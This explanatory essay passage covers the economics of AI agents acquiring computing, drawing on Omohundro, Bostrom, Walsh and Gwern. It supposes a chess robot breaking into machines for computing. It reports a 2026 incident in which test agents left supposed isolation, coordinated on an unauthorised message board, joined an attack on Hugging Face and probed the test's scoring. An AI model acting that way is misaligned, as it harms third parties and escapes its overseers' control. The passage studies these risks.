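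But some better algorithms increase the demand for computing. Suppose an agent solving 3-SAT formulas switches from trying every assignment, which takes about 2ⁿ steps for n variables, to a randomised method that takes about 1.308ⁿ. If each further variable is worth $100, the optimal spending on computing rises from $144 to $372, because each doubling of computing now adds about 2.6 variables instead of one. At one cent per billion steps, the agent can then handle about 116 variables instead of about 44. Spending rises because the new method lowers the base of the exponential, whereas a speedup by a fixed factor would leave it unchanged.

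An agent can also settle for an approximate answer, as most travellers with forty towns to visit should. Or it can replace part of the computation with a measurement. Learning a fact that settles ten binary choices lets it search to the same depth with about a thousandth of the computing. Gwern gives the example of a self-driving car that interprets what it sees less well than a human driver does. Engineers can fit the car with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so that it has less to work out from images.

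Simplifying the environment is sometimes easier than predicting it. Warehouse owners paint white lines or put barcode tags on the floor so that their robots always know where they are. Freeman Dyson, summarising a lecture on weather prediction that John von Neumann gave around 1950, put the idea this way: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." An agent that can't compute where a pinball will go could fit a channel that guides it. But the channel takes material and labour, so an agent that uses less computing may want more of other resources.

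Bostrom writes that an agent may also have little need for intelligence of its own if it has reliable expert advice, and that intelligence may not be worth the effort or processing it requires. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

### Would advanced AI systems seek more computing?

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless their designers explicitly counteract them. One is to improve themselves. In a talk the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he adds that they will want space, time, matter and energy, because more of these would help with almost any goal. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It needs computing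 power to search for moves, so it has a reason to break into other machines.

Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that if a system's goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, it should try to get more resources. This leaves out what the system could lose by trying. Suppose the robot's foresight is worth as much as the agent's in the table, with two options per move. Breaking into enough machines to have a thousand times its present computing would let it look about ten moves further ahead, which would be worth $1,000. If getting caught would cost it $10,000, the theft pays only if the chance of getting caught is below about one in ten. Slow returns therefore weaken the incentive to take large risks for more computing, provided the agent has something to lose.

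Bostrom's version includes such costs. He calls an aim *instrumentally convergent* if achieving it would help with a wide range of final goals, and he lists cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources as examples. He expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in the special case where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence. He also expects advanced technology to make resources extremely cheap, since one successful self-reproducing probe could start colonising much of the observable universe. In the model, demand for computing is almost unlimited when its price is close to zero, even though a billion times more computing would add only thirty moves.

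Some critics doubt that the argument applies to existing methods. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside its search space. The program chooses only among legal moves, so it can't choose to rent a faster computer. This objection is good if the chess robot is an ordinary chess engine. It is weaker against a system that can write programs, use the internet and spend money, because such a system can consider acquiring computing.

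A separate group of arguments concerns how much additional computing could achieve. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) argues against the idea that machines will improve themselves at an exponential rate and leave human intelligence far behind. He doesn't deny that machines will exceed human intelligence, which he expected within 30 or 40 years, but he writes that even exponential growth is not enough for some problems. For example, if computing power doubles every two years, an agent that lists every possible tour of forty towns has to wait more than ten years before it can do the same for forty-one towns in the same time, because there are forty times as many tours. Growth in computing also can't make an undecidable problem decidable.

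Walsh also argues that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) counters with suggestions that an AI might develop more powerful mental representations than humans have and might think up to a million times faster. The benefit of such speed depends on the problem. It would let a brute-force search handle only about twenty more binary choices in the same time, but it would cut the trillion squarings from 32 years to 17 minutes.

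Walsh points out that if each improvement is half as large as the one before, a system can improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, quotes Roman Yampolskiy's similar view that improvements become rarer and smaller after the easy ones. But even if diminishing returns limit the total improvement, they don't remove the incentive to improve. If the improvements are worth $100, $50, $25, $12.50 and so on, and each costs $10, the first four are still worth making.

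The writer Ramez Naam tried to quantify such limits. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that the AI could do better by copying itself, and that Naam holds the amount of computing fixed. If the next improvement is harder, the AI can use more machines. On this view, diminishing returns give an AI a reason to acquire computing, although whether the improvement is worth the machines still depends on their price.

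Gwern rejects almost every step of the general argument from complexity. That argument holds that most important tasks are intractable, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, and its rewards and the long-term consequences are therefore only slightly greater. Gwern replies that hardness proofs usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, and an agent can often approximate the answer or change the problem. Two agents facing the same exponential growth can still differ greatly in speed, and small advantages can accumulate over many decisions. Aaronson similarly argues that to defeat humanity, machines would only need better rules of thumb than people have, not fast solutions to every NP problem.

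Walsh anticipates part of this reply, conceding that much of AI consists of finding rules of thumb for problems that are intractable in the worst case. He adds that these rules have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some problems well, even approximately. The hardness results for approximation show that he is right. But a problem that no agent can solve well gives none of them an advantage, so it doesn't limit how far one agent can get ahead of another on other problems.

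Gwern uses animal brains as one example of how slow returns can have large consequences. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. He sees diminishing returns throughout this range, since a cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem correspondingly better at catching mice. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as cats, have transformed the planet. The comparison is suggestive, but humans also have language and can build on earlier generations' knowledge, so the number of neurons can't explain the whole difference. His examples of races and stock-market investing are more straightforward, but they are contests, and an agent without rivals would gain much less from a small improvement.

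A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* thinks Gwern dismisses complexity theory too quickly. The commenter writes that the field's results are still a decent guide to how hard a problem is, especially if one considers the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer instead of the worst-case difficulty of finding an exact one. The average is usually more useful to an agent deciding how much computing to buy, but it is harder to establish because it depends on which cases the agent will meet.

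An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about what AI systems seek in practice. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and some tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve legitimately. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board they had set up without permission, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. But Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the investigation, said in September that they had also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that a general capability might be useful to the group.

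This fits Omohundro's prediction better than the view that such systems pursue goals only inside a fixed search space. It is weaker evidence about computing, since the agents mostly sought access and information, and more computing would not have made an impossible task possible. It also doesn't test whether slow returns restrain an agent that has to pay for computing. If an agent pays nothing for the machines it uses and risks nothing by taking them, k is zero, and under the model there is no point at which it should stop acquiring more.
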